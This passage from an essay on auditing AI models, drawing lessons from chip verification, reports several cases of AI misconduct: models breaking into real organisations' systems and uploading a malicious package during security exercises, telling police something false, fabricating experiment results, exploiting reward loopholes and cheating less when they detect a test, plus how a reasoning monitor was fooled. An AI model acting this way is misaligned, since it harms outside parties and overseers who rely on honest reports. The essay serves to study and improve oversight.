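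Which other faults count as related depends on how the fault is described. Anthropic says that most of the behaviours in its report are kinds of "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The police tip fits this description poorly, because no rule against using forms stood in the way. The most closely related faults may be other cases in which a model tells an outsider something false to finish a task, and training against persistence might not prevent those.

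### Reproducing a fault that comes and goes

A language model can act differently when rerun from the same prompt, so reproducing an escape means estimating how often it happens. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an outside partner's faulty set-up had left them connected.

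The researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts, sometimes after editing the evidence the models saw. One internal research model had originally stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns. The original transcript alone therefore made it look safer than it was. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

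The researchers also built a simulated version of that incident. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% implies for real systems. Chip engineers don't have this problem when they repeat a faulty division, because a chip can't detect that it is being tested.

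Anthropic explains that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe because they had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. The company has added one and has also replayed the incidents through its newer safeguards. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that the environment was simulated and the monitor accepted this. Replaying a missed fault through each check is an easy way to find out which checks would work next time.

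Anthropic searched for related incidents twice. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. That search overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access, and a fourth incident, from January, turned up among them in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Because it looked for serious cases, it is weak evidence about milder ones such as the police tip, which Anthropic did not find until 28 September.

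A new test can also become less useful once developers train against it. A division test works just as well on the next chip, but a model may learn to behave well only in the exact situation tested. Auditors should therefore write several variants of the test for each escape and keep some out of training.

### A missed behaviour and a wrong explanation

In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's stated beliefs. It now thinks the models read the evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on. An analysis of Mythos 5's activations weakly suggested that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

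The break-ins and the mistaken explanation are different kinds of error, because the audits before release missed a behaviour, while the July report described it correctly but gave the wrong reason for it. The July explanation relied on the model's written reasoning, but an audit of activations can also give the wrong reason for a behaviour. For example, auditors might report that a certain feature causes the sleeper agent's insecure code. They could later discover that this finding is wrong without seeing any new behaviour from the model, by learning that removing random features of the same size has the same effect as removing that one.

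Auditors should list missed behaviours and wrong findings separately. After a missed behaviour, they need to test that behaviour in more contexts. After a wrong finding, they need to review every other conclusion that rests on the same method, including reassuring ones about behaviours that have never caused trouble. If they put both on one list, a team that published many explanations and later corrected some would appear to have missed more dangerous behaviour than a team that explained nothing.

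### A minimal escape record

The following record for missed behaviours is a proposal, adapted from the chip examples. It should be short enough that people fill it in:

- the trigger, context and effect, in both precise and general terms
- the standard the behaviour broke, and who decided that it was a fault
- how often it happens when someone repeats the situation
- the dates on which it happened, someone detected it, and the people affected were told
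- the cause, or the competing explanations if nobody is sure
- the status of the matching cell in the audit plan
- the new test, the new coverage item, and the relatives found

The status of the cell is the entry that makes a coverage plan pay off after the audit, because the right response depends on it:

| Status before the escape | What went wrong | What to do beyond fixing the fault |
|---|---|---|
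| Not in the plan | Nobody thought of the behaviour or the context | Add it, and look for similar omissions |
| Hole | The auditors knew they had not looked | Reconsider how they rank the remaining holes |
| Waived | The reason for the waiver was wrong | Reopen other waivers with the same reason |
| Checked, claim held | The method or the evidence was too weak | Recheck other cells that rely on the same method |

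Under this scheme, Anthropic's security incidents belong in the top row, because nobody had thought to test that kind of exercise. An escape from a cell marked "checked" is the most damaging, because readers had a specific reason to think the behaviour was absent.

### The share of faults found before release

With such records, a developer can calculate a simple ratio:

share found before release = (faults found before release) / (all faults found so far).

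If auditors found 40 faults before release and users found 10 afterwards, the auditors caught 40/50, or 80%, of the known faults. If this share falls from one model to the next, audits may be getting worse. But the formula leaves out faults that nobody has found, so a developer can also raise the share by not looking for faults after release.

Suppose a model has 100 faults, and the audit finds 40 of them. The table shows how the ratio depends on what happens to the other 60:

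| Share of remaining faults detected after release | Faults found after release | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 40% |
| 50% | 30 | 57% |
| 10% | 6 | 87% |
| 0% | 0 | 100% |

The audit is equally good in every row. A developer's ratio will fall when it starts searching its transcripts properly, as Anthropic's would have when its count of security incidents went from three to four. Anyone who calculated the ratio on 27 September would also have left out the police tip, which was already ten weeks old.

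A published ratio therefore needs to cover a fixed period, such as the first year after release, and to state how much use the developer monitored and how. The developer could also plant known incidents in its logs and report how many its monitoring catches. The same caution applies to these results as to those from faults planted in a model.

The developer must also merge duplicates in the same way before and after release. Counting every variant the auditors found, but only one fault for each family users reported, would raise the ratio considerably. The ratio also gives every fault equal weight, so the Pentium's division bug would count the same as any other of the 21 errata on Intel's 1995 list.

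## How to budget the work as designs and models grow

Every escape adds tests and coverage items to a plan that was already too long to finish, so someone has to choose which work to fund. Companies seldom publish what they spent on verification and what they got for it, but Intel did for the Pentium 4.

### The Pentium 4 as a worked budget

Intel's verification team began with ten people who had worked on the earlier Pentium Pro processor. They had to plan the verification while hiring a team, and Bentley reports that recruiting at one stage took a quarter of their total effort. About 40 people joined in 1997 and another 20 in 1998, most of them new graduates who needed training. The enlarged team found almost 5,000 of the 7,855 bugs filed before tape-out, and people outside the team found the rest, more than a third of the total.

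The team's several thousand computers were busy more than 90% of the time. By tape-out they were simulating 5 to 6 billion clock cycles a week and had simulated 2.384 × 10¹¹ in total. A one-gigahertz processor runs that many cycles in about four minutes, though Bentley says two. Even at the final weekly rate, the total would have taken about ten months to simulate, so a team that started late could not have caught up in the last few weeks.

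| How the team found the bug | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating clusters (groups of related units) | 3,411 | 43% |
| Simulating the full chip | 2,398 | 31% |
| Reading the code | 1,554 | 20% |
| Formal verification, comparing RTL with circuit schematics, and minor methods | 492 | 6% |

Intel found 350% more bugs in the new design than at the same stage of the Pentium Pro. The new design was much more complex and reused almost nothing from earlier ones, so it probably contained more faults. But Intel also searched harder, with methods it had hardly used before, and the bug count alone doesn't show how much each cause contributed to the increase.

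### Blocks before the whole, and proof where bugs had escaped

Intel tested clusters first because engineers needed more than six months to assemble a full-chip model that mostly worked, but they could test a unit inside its cluster as soon as a designer released the code. Cluster models also ran much faster than the full chip, and a serious bug in one cluster didn't stop work on the others. Every change had to be released and pass at cluster level before it went into the full-chip model.

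The arrangement took a lot of work. Engineers had to write code that imitated each cluster's neighbours and maintain it for the whole project. This code had many bugs of its own, which aren't included in the total of 7,855. Cluster tests also couldn't replace full-chip simulation, which still found 2,398 bugs.

Intel concentrated its proofs on the floating-point units and the instruction decoder because bugs in both had escaped into released chips. Proof found about 100 bugs. Other checks would probably have missed about 20 of them, including two that could have led to a recall. But the 100 were little more than 1% of the total, so a manager who looked only at that number might have cut the proof work first.

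The table therefore doesn't show which method found the most bugs for the effort. Bentley doesn't give the hours spent on each, and cluster tests ran first, so they could catch bugs that full-chip tests might have found later.

Checks also cost money after someone has written them. Intel's team for power-saving features had five people at its peak and still needed two when it was mostly rerunning existing checks on new versions of the design.

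### Whether effort has kept up with complexity

Verification takes roughly half of project time, according to Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). Siemens EDA and Wilson Research Group have surveyed the industry since 2007, modelling the surveys on two studies from 2002 and 2004. The latest round had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on integrated circuits and 284 on FPGAs, chips whose logic customers can reconfigure after manufacture.

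Siemens' *Part 12*, on the 2022 survey, reports that for about 20 years, around 30% of integrated-circuit projects could go into production with their first silicon. Siemens still reported 32% in 2020. The rate has fallen in every survey since, and more projects were late in 2024 than in 2022, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*.

| Survey | First-silicon success | Projects behind schedule |
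|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32% | 68% |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | 14.4% | 75% |
| 2026 | 5% | most |

The drop between 2022 and 2024 is the hardest to interpret. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that until 2022 the survey recruited from industry lists, including members of Siemens' own training site, and from 2024 it used a sample provider that screened participants. So some of the drop may come from asking different people. However, Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes the 2024 sample as drawn from industry lists.

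The 14.4% and 5% figures are both from the same side of that change. If all 320 integrated-circuit participants answered the question, 5% is about 16 people. Treating the 320 as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 8%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall.

Siemens writes the survey questions, analyses the answers and sells verification tools. Its chief verification scientist, Harry Foster, wrote a 2025 article called *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*. He partly blamed the trend on car makers and cloud companies that were new to chip design, then recommended a Siemens product. Writing about the 2026 results for Siemens EDA, he was more careful and warned against choosing a single explanation, such as too few engineers, poor methods or larger designs.

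First-silicon success is also an imperfect measure of verification. Semiconductor Engineering quotes an executive at Synopsys, another maker of design tools, as saying that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. A company that has already paid for another round may expect faults in its first chips.

Chip companies greatly increased their verification effort. Siemens' *Part 8* reports that demand for verification engineers grew by 6.2% a year between 2007 and 2022, compared with 2.7% for designers. Over 15 years, those rates multiply the number of verification engineers by about 2.5 and the number of designers by about 1.5. By 2022 an average project had as many verification engineers as designers, and processor projects often had five times as many. Designers also spent 49% of their time on verification, so on a project with equal numbers of each, about three-quarters of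 all engineering effort went into verification.

Verification complexity grows roughly as the square of design complexity, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Trouble Ahead For IC Verification*. By that rule, 2.5 times as many engineers could keep up with a design only about 1.6 times as complex. Chip complexity grew far more than that in 15 years, so most of the added verification capacity must have come from better tools and methods.

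Earlier warnings were premature. In 2007, Patra's *On the cusp of a validation wall* warned that validation was becoming unaffordable. Intel had gone from one person testing finished chips for every five designers in 2002 to one for every three in 2005. Yet first-silicon success stayed near 30% for more than a decade, which suggests that effort and tools together kept up. The recent figures suggest that they no longer do. AI hasn't yet reversed the decline, although Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* describes its use in verification as widespread.

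### What it costs to look inside a model

An audit team first needs tools, such as transcoders, for the model it is examining, and a budget based only on the final training run would be far too small. Training a transcoder for one layer usually takes about three hours on a single H200, a high-end graphics processor (GPU), according to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). Five transcoders covering all layers of the open model Gemma 3 4B took about 140 GPU-hours, but training runs and trials of different settings at just one layer took about 300 GPU-hours. Training the transcoders for *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) took about 800 hours on a newer GPU, including debugging.

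The amount of training text is also a poor guide to how much compute is needed. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for a 1-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens (word fragments). Training took 17 hours on eight GPUs, or 136 GPU-hours, and the activations filled about 20 terabytes before compression. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used more text, about 400 million tokens, to compare two training stages of a model of similar size, but needed only about six hours on one older GPU. Its dictionary had 16,384 features, while the cross-layer transcoder had more than a million.

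The computing resources needed for tools that connect layers grow quickly with model size. In a simple cross-layer transcoder, features from each layer feed into every later one, so computation grows with the square of the number of layers. Tripling the number of layers takes about nine times as much computation. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) made computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers by skipping inactive features, but the number of weights still grows with the square. They trained such transcoders only for the two smallest of their five models.

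Google DeepMind (2025) reports that its full set of interpretability tools required about 110 petabytes of storage. An earlier set for Gemma 2 used about 15% as much computing as training the 9-billion-parameter version of that model (Google DeepMind, 2024). An auditor with a specific question needs only a small part of such a set.

Running the tools can take more compute than training them. Tracing one circuit in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* took about three GPU-hours. At that rate, tracing 1,000 prompts would take 3,000 GPU-hours, more than 20 times the compute used to train the five transcoders that covered every layer of Gemma 3 4B. However, that circuit explained a steering direction, and tracing an ordinary prompt may take less compute.

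People also need time to read the results. Draye and colleagues note that attribution graphs can grow to hundreds of nodes and become hard to analyse. Assuming a person needs one minute per node, a graph of 300 nodes takes five hours. At the same speed, reading every feature in their transcoder would take about 17,500 hours, or nearly nine years of full-time work.

Researchers therefore have language models do much of the reading. One evaluation in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* used 50,000 to 80,000 judgements by Claude. In Anthropic's search for security incidents, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts. At a minute each, one person would have needed about 77 working years to review them.

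Rerunning an automated investigator takes little compute. The agent in AuditBench wrote 25,000 tokens per run, so 1,000 runs produce 25 million tokens. But repeated runs don't give independent chances of success, because an agent with an average success rate of 35.5% may find some behaviours almost every time and others never. After a few failures, a different method may be more useful than another run.

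### Sharing the cost between models

A new model normally needs new tools, because its activations don't have the same meaning as those of the previous one. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) try to reduce the work repeated for each model. They trained one dictionary of 65,536 features, which they call an atlas, jointly on the activations of four open models, so its features need describing only once.

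To attach a new model, the auditor runs the same text through it and the four reference models, then fits a table of weights *D* so that

*h* ≈ *D* *z*,

where *h* is the new model's activations and *z* lists the strength of each atlas feature, calculated from the reference models. The auditor then trains a small sparse autoencoder on whatever *D z* fails to reproduce. Features found there may be peculiar to the new model.

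In the comparison, retraining an ordinary sparse autoencoder took 400 million tokens per model. Building the atlas took 600 million, because each of the four reference models had to process the same 150 million tokens. Attaching a model to the atlas took a fit on 52,622 tokens, plus 360 transcripts for the small autoencoder. Counting only the text that models process, the atlas takes more tokens for one audit but fewer from the second audit onwards. Ten audits would take about 600 million tokens with the atlas and 4 billion with retraining.

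Token counts leave out some of the computation needed to use the atlas, because the reference models also have to process every text the auditor examines through it. A broader search also needs more training. When Wu and Che looked for differences in Mistral, one of the two models they tested, without targeting a planted objective, the small autoencoder processed 5.2 million token positions, counting repeats, which is still only about 1/77 of 400 million.

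The method that needs less compute did well in a controlled test. Wu and Che planted three objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, in copies of Mistral and Qwen. The method's top-ranked feature matched the planted objective in all six runs. The best match ranked 12th on average with a retrained autoencoder and 9th with a crosscoder trained on two models. Wu and Che ran these alternatives only on Mistral, because repeating them on Qwen would have doubled the compute needed for retraining.

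However, they ranked features by comparing transcripts that showed the objective with transcripts that didn't. An auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for can't make that comparison. A fault shared by all the reference models would also be in the atlas, so it wouldn't stand out.

This approach saves less reading time on an unusual model. The atlas fitted Qwen much less well than Mistral, and the small autoencoder found 6,723 active features in what the atlas didn't capture, compared with 2,939 for Mistral. At one minute per feature, reading them would take 112 hours instead of 49.

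### Two chip economies that fail for models

Intel could test a cluster by itself because designers had defined what its neighbours might send it. The layers of a language model also have clear boundaries, since each one passes on a list of numbers of known length. But no document specifies which lists the next layer should receive or what they mean, so an auditor can't write a substitute for the neighbouring layers. The auditor can only record activations from real prompts, which requires running the whole model.

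A mechanism may also be spread over several layers, and McDougall and colleagues warn that tools trained on each layer separately can show only part of it. Auditors can still test the ordinary software around a model block by block, but that doesn't reduce the work of examining the model itself.

Reusing tests across generations works for chips if the tests state a lasting requirement. Intel reran its Pentium 4 proofs on the first processor derived from the design and found a complex floating-point bug. But the team found nothing important when it ran tests inherited from earlier projects. Those tests had little documentation, nobody knew their coverage, and many had been written to catch bugs in processors that Intel no longer made.

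Auditors can reuse prompts and claims about behaviour, although a new model may have seen the prompts in training. Probes and dictionaries of features are much harder to reuse, and reusing them works best between closely related models. McDougall and colleagues trained tools on the basic version of each Gemma 3 model, then adapted them to the version trained to follow instructions, which was faster than training new ones from scratch. For a new model family, the auditor should budget for new tools, or for attaching the model to an atlas and examining whatever doesn't fit.

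### Allocating eight weeks

Auditors could choose work by its expected yield:

faults found per week = (faults expected) × (chance of finding each) / (weeks of work).

Suppose a team has eight weeks to audit a coding assistant. All the figures below are invented, and the weeks include an allowance for computing.

| Work | Weeks | Faults expected | Chance of finding each | Faults found | Found per week |
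|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated investigators on agent sessions | 2 | 4 | 40% | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| Another round with the same investigators | 2 | 2.4 left | 10% | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Tracing wrong answers to one-off requests | 4 | 2 | 20% | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| Probes and interventions for a hidden trigger | 4 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.3 | 0.075 |

The chance of success falls to 10% in the repeat round because the remaining faults are mostly ones these investigators are bad at finding. The 0.5 in the bottom row means the team thinks a trigger is as likely to be present as absent.

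If every fault counts equally, the team does everything except search for the trigger and expects to find 2.24 faults. But if it considers a hidden trigger ten times as serious as any other fault, the search is worth 3 points over four weeks, or 0.75 a week, and replaces the tracing. The team then expects to find slightly fewer faults, 2.14, but has a 30% chance of finding a trigger. Intel's proofs were worth doing for a similar reason.

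The 60% is the least reliable number, because it would probably come from planted triggers, and real ones may be harder to find. But in this example, the search is still better than tracing unless the chance of detecting a real trigger is below 8%. Calculating this threshold is easier than agreeing on the true chance, and it shows whether the disagreement affects the decision.

Records from earlier audits can help auditors estimate how many faults to expect, but they can also mislead. The memory cluster accounted for about a quarter of the bugs on both the Pentium Pro and the Pentium 4, so the old figure would have been a good guide. But microcode fell from over 30% of the bugs to less than 14%, because the Pentium 4 reused many algorithms that Intel had already worked out. A team that copied the old budget would have put too much effort into microcode. Auditors should therefore recalculate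 the table after the first two weeks, using what the investigators have found.

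## When to stop an audit and what it then supports

When the eight weeks end, the auditors won't have covered everything in their plan and will probably have missed some faults. Chip teams also stop before the work is complete, but they decide well in advance what they must achieve before stopping.

### Criteria written a year early

Intel's Pentium 4 team drew up an extensive list of tape-out criteria and reviewed it more than a year in advance. Bentley writes that experience had taught Intel not to leave this until shortly before tape-out. If a team sets its coverage target a month before the deadline, when coverage is at 80%, it will be tempted to set the target at 80%.

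Intel's goal for tape-out was only that the first chips work well enough to start operating systems and run applications, so that engineers could continue testing in the laboratory. Qualifying the processor for production took another ten months, a company record for a new design of this type. Tape-out therefore meant that the design was worth manufacturing for further tests, but selling it required more evidence. Audits can also support smaller or larger decisions, from letting a developer's own staff use a model, to giving it to a few vetted customers, to releasing it to everyone.

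The AmpereOne team required 90% of its tests to come within 10% of the reference model on speed, and all of them to be free of functional errors. It makes sense to tolerate some misses on speed but none on correctness, because a wrong result can lead to a recall, while a slightly slow program is only a disappointment. Auditors could likewise accept a few unexplained wrong answers but keep the audit open until they have explained every case they found of a model hiding what it did.

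### When fewer bugs mean stale tests

The Pentium 4 team watched cycles run, coverage gained and bugs found together, because a falling bug count has several possible causes. Suppose the number of bugs found each week drops from 40 to 5 over two months:

| Tests run each week | New coverage items hit each week | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Many | The tests reach new situations and find few faults there |
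| Steady | Almost none | The tests keep repeating the same situations |
| Falling | Falling | The team is testing less |

Only the top row is a reason to stop, and even then the checkers may be too weak to detect faults, so teams also plant faults to test them. Intel ran its inherited tests after its new tests had already exposed thousands of bugs. The inherited tests found nothing important, and Intel concluded that they were no longer worth keeping. Without the new tests' results, the same finding could have suggested that the design was clean.

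Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a similar problem with training tasks in which a model operates a computer. Anthropic looks for loopholes in new tasks by having models try to exploit them. The computer-use tasks had passed this check, but during the training of Mythos 5.1 reviewers noticed that some of them rewarded the model for guessing passwords. Anthropic then audited every computer-use environment and found that around half encouraged cheating or made it possible. The earlier checks had missed some loopholes because they used older, weaker models that couldn't find them, and Anthropic hadn't rechecked the older environments after improving its method.

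### The statistics of finding nothing

Suppose auditors run *n* prompts and see no failures. If the model fails on a share *p* of such prompts, and the prompts are independent, then

chance of a clean result = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The auditors can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

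because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

For 3,000 prompts the bound is 3/3,000, so the auditors can report a failure rate of at most about 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. A model that failed at that rate would fail three times on average during the audit, and would get through without a failure only about 5% of the time. A model within this bound that answers a million similar prompts a day could still fail 1,000 times a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditors would need three million prompts without a failure.

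The formula also assumes that the auditors notice every failure and that no prompt is a near copy of another. If they notice only a share *d* of the failures, the bound becomes 3/(*d* × *n*). Near copies reduce the effective *n*, because a model that handles one of them correctly will probably handle the others correctly.

| 3,000 clean results | Calculation | Bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
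| Independent prompts, every failure noticed | 3/3,000 | 0.1% |
| Independent prompts, 60% of failures noticed | 3/(0.6 × 3,000) | 0.17% |
| 100 prompts in 30 near copies each, every failure noticed | 3/100 | 3% |
| 100 prompts in 30 near copies each, 60% of failures noticed | 3/(0.6 × 100) | 5% |

All these bounds apply only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. Suppose a sleeper agent's trigger appears in one ordinary prompt in a million. The chance that 3,000 ordinary prompts include it is about 0.3%, so the audit will almost certainly find no failures. The bound is still correct, because the model fails on far fewer than 0.1% of ordinary prompts. But whoever planted the trigger will type it on purpose, and the model may then fail every time.

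Rare behaviour without a trigger is also easy to miss. When monitoring its staff's use of its models, Anthropic found Fable 5.1 getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses. If the rate were exactly 0.01%, a random sample of 4,000 responses would contain no examples about two-thirds of the time.

A model might deliberately misbehave so rarely that a small audit would miss it, though it would still affect some people across a large number of users. To test whether Mythos 5.1 could do this, Anthropic told it to take a harmless action, such as naming a variable "foo", in 1% of cases. In three settings, the model had to find its own source of randomness. It should have taken the action about 40 times in the 4,000 samples of each setting, but it never did, which puts its rate below about 0.075%. Anthropic concludes that the model is bad at following such a plan, but finds this only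 partly reassuring, because a model that acted even more rarely than it intended would be harder to catch with a test of fixed size.

### Models that recognise tests

The 3/*n* bound fails completely if a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, because such a model would pass three million prompts as easily as 3,000. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides early evidence of a milder effect, from an experiment with a task that made cheating easy. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

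The result is tentative and comes from one artificial environment. If it holds more widely, an audit that looked like a labelled benchmark to Fable 5.2 would underestimate this kind of cheating almost fivefold. The grading can also go wrong. In other environments, Fable 5.2 described its work so convincingly that peralice at first thought the graders had wrongly accused it of cheating. On closer inspection, the numbers in its code differed from the ones it had reported.

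A small test in the right conditions can reveal more than a large one elsewhere. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. At that 21% failure rate, finding the behaviour depended on testing the model in those conditions rather than on using a larger sample.

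### One developer's audit, judged by these standards

The September 2026 system card is a good test case because Anthropic publishes more about its audit than most readers could check. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone and Mythos only to vetted users.

The broadest part of the assessment is an automated behavioural audit. An investigator model invents the details of a scenario, plays the user, and supplies tools. A judge model then scores the tested model's behaviour on several dozen qualities. Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions for each model, based on about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. A session can contain dozens of conversations.

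The audit has a denominator, but the 3/*n* formula doesn't apply because Anthropic chose the scenarios to be revealing rather than drawing them from ordinary use. Anthropic says the scores are valuable mainly for comparing models. Mythos 5.1 came out slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour and better than Mythos 5. Anthropic names no score at which the model would have failed. With comparisons alone, a developer could release several models in a row, each slightly worse than the last, without any of them failing the audit.

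Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar complaint about the biological tests in the next system card. The scores had risen again, and Anthropic judged them still too low to trigger stricter rules, but did not make clear what score would be high enough. Mowshowitz thinks this approach has mostly led to good decisions, but doubts that it would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

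### What Anthropic named as unexamined

Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots in the behavioural audit:

- scenarios that don't unfold as real ones would
- flaws in the simulated computers that reveal the test
- very long tasks
- several models working together
- languages other than English
- subtle changes in behaviour after a user has broken through the safeguards
- tasks that are impossible without breaking the rules

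This is close to a chip team's list of coverage holes, and it shows where a clean result means least. It would be more useful with numbers. For example, Anthropic writes that its coverage of long tasks is "more limited", but a reader can't tell whether that means 400 sessions or four.

Anthropic also had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the assessment with the company's internal discussions. The model rated the draft as accurate but flagged that the list left out some gaps staff had identified, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that behavioural tests are inherently limited here, because no feasible number of sessions could characterise behaviours that rare. The statistics support this, since even 4,100 clean and independent results would only bound a failure rate at about 0.07%. But a gap that behavioural tests can't close still belongs on the list.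 A chip team would record it in a waiver with the reason, so that someone could look for another method. The obvious candidate here is examining the model's internals.

### What the white-box analysis examined

Anthropic did examine the model's internals. A natural language autoencoder described the model's activations in English. A Claude-based investigator read these descriptions alongside transcripts and looked for places where the descriptions differed from what the model had written. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed them. The card describes ten patterns. In one, the model believes it is in a test that gives it a chance to take an unauthorised action, and it takes the action anyway.

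One example is convincing because a reader can confirm it without trusting the tool. The model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". It could not run code in that session, so there were no runs. The tool's descriptions of the model's activations labeled the passage an invented account of an experiment.

The analysis is much weaker evidence about the model as a whole. Anthropic applied it to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and doesn't say how many there were. It also doesn't name a result that it had decided beforehand would count as a serious problem. Anthropic concludes that none of the patterns indicates a significant misalignment concern, but a reader can't work out how common any of them is, or how often they occur in transcripts that looked harmless.

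The activations also came from an early version of the model, while Anthropic ran most of the other tests on the final one. Training continued after the early version, so the findings may not hold for the final model. For the same reason, Intel had to rerun its proofs whenever the RTL changed.

The white-box analysis could easily have had a denominator, as another part of the card shows. Anthropic randomly sampled the model's transcripts to check whether it was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities.

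| Part of the assessment | How Anthropic chose the material | Amount examined |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural audit | Mostly handwritten scenarios | About 4,100 sessions |
| White-box analysis | Transcripts that monitoring had flagged | Not stated |
| Check for underperformance, biology and chemistry | Random sample | 500 transcripts |
| Check for underperformance, cybersecurity | Random sample | 300 transcripts |

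A grader model rated none of the 800 transcripts above 1 out of 10 for underperforming on purpose. If the grader is reliable, this puts the share of transcripts with deliberate underperformance below about 0.6% in the biology and chemistry tests and 1% in the cybersecurity tests. The check used only the transcripts, not the activations, so it would miss underperformance that left no visible sign.

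### The newer card and an outside review

Anthropic released the next version ten weeks later, on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The new system card covers some of the earlier gaps. Mowshowitz's list of its contents includes a section on impossible tasks, which had been on the September list of blind spots, and another on whether the model publishes harmful material to public software libraries, as Mythos 5 did in one of the security incidents.

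The white-box results now have a denominator too, the number of transcripts from the behavioural audit. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and Anthropic reports the share scoring 6 or more, meaning that the activations connect a state to a concrete choice by the model. For awareness of being tested, the share was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the source of these figures, criticises the card for describing the measure confusingly and for offering hardly any estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour. The second problem matters more. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, the audit scores are too favourable. If it treats the test as a game with nothing at stake, it may behave worse than it would with real users.

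Outside reviewers at the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the research institute Simula, compared an earlier card, the one for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with four older Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because they depend on internal test systems, very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. The reviewers also found that the card reported worsening safety results under a reassuring headline. In one of these results, from a test by the UK institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The reviewers saw similar problems in the other companies' cards, and thought Anthropic disclosed more than its competitors about how its models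 compare with others.

The criticism of the headline applies less to the September card, which mentions several regressions in its opening summary, including that the model is less honest under pressure. The criticism about reproducing results still applies, because some audit sessions use Anthropic's own code and records of its staff's work, so nobody outside the company can rerun them. Simula reviewed documents and did not test the models, so its review can establish whether a report supports its conclusions, but not whether the auditors overlooked a fault.

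### Whether an audit should decide a release

Researchers disagree about what kind of evidence developers should need before releasing a model. Some argue that developers must examine a model's internals as well as its behaviour, because behavioural tests can't verify the safety claims people now demand, such as that a model has no hidden objective. The 3/*n* bound is a good argument for this view, because testing a sample of situations can't establish a claim about all of them, and if the model recognises tests, even the claim about the sample is weaker.

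Others argue that developers should not have to understand a model's internals before deploying it. The current state of the tools is a strong reason to agree. If the best-known tracing method gives a satisfactory explanation for about a quarter of prompts, a strict requirement would stop every release, while a loose one would let developers pass with a few attractive examples. A developer may also be able to limit harm without understanding its cause, for instance by blocking dangerous actions as they happen. Chip design offers a precedent for release without full verification, since Intel sold the Pentium 4 with only parts of it proved correct.

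Much of the disagreement goes away if the required evidence depends on the claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into separate claims. One is that severe, unknown misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". The report supports this with four arguments, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training these models received, and the alignment assessment. Other claims concern the safeguards that would limit the harm if a model were misaligned. A claim about hidden misalignment needs evidence from inside the model, or an admission that the evidence is weak, while a claim about safeguards needs tests of those safeguards.

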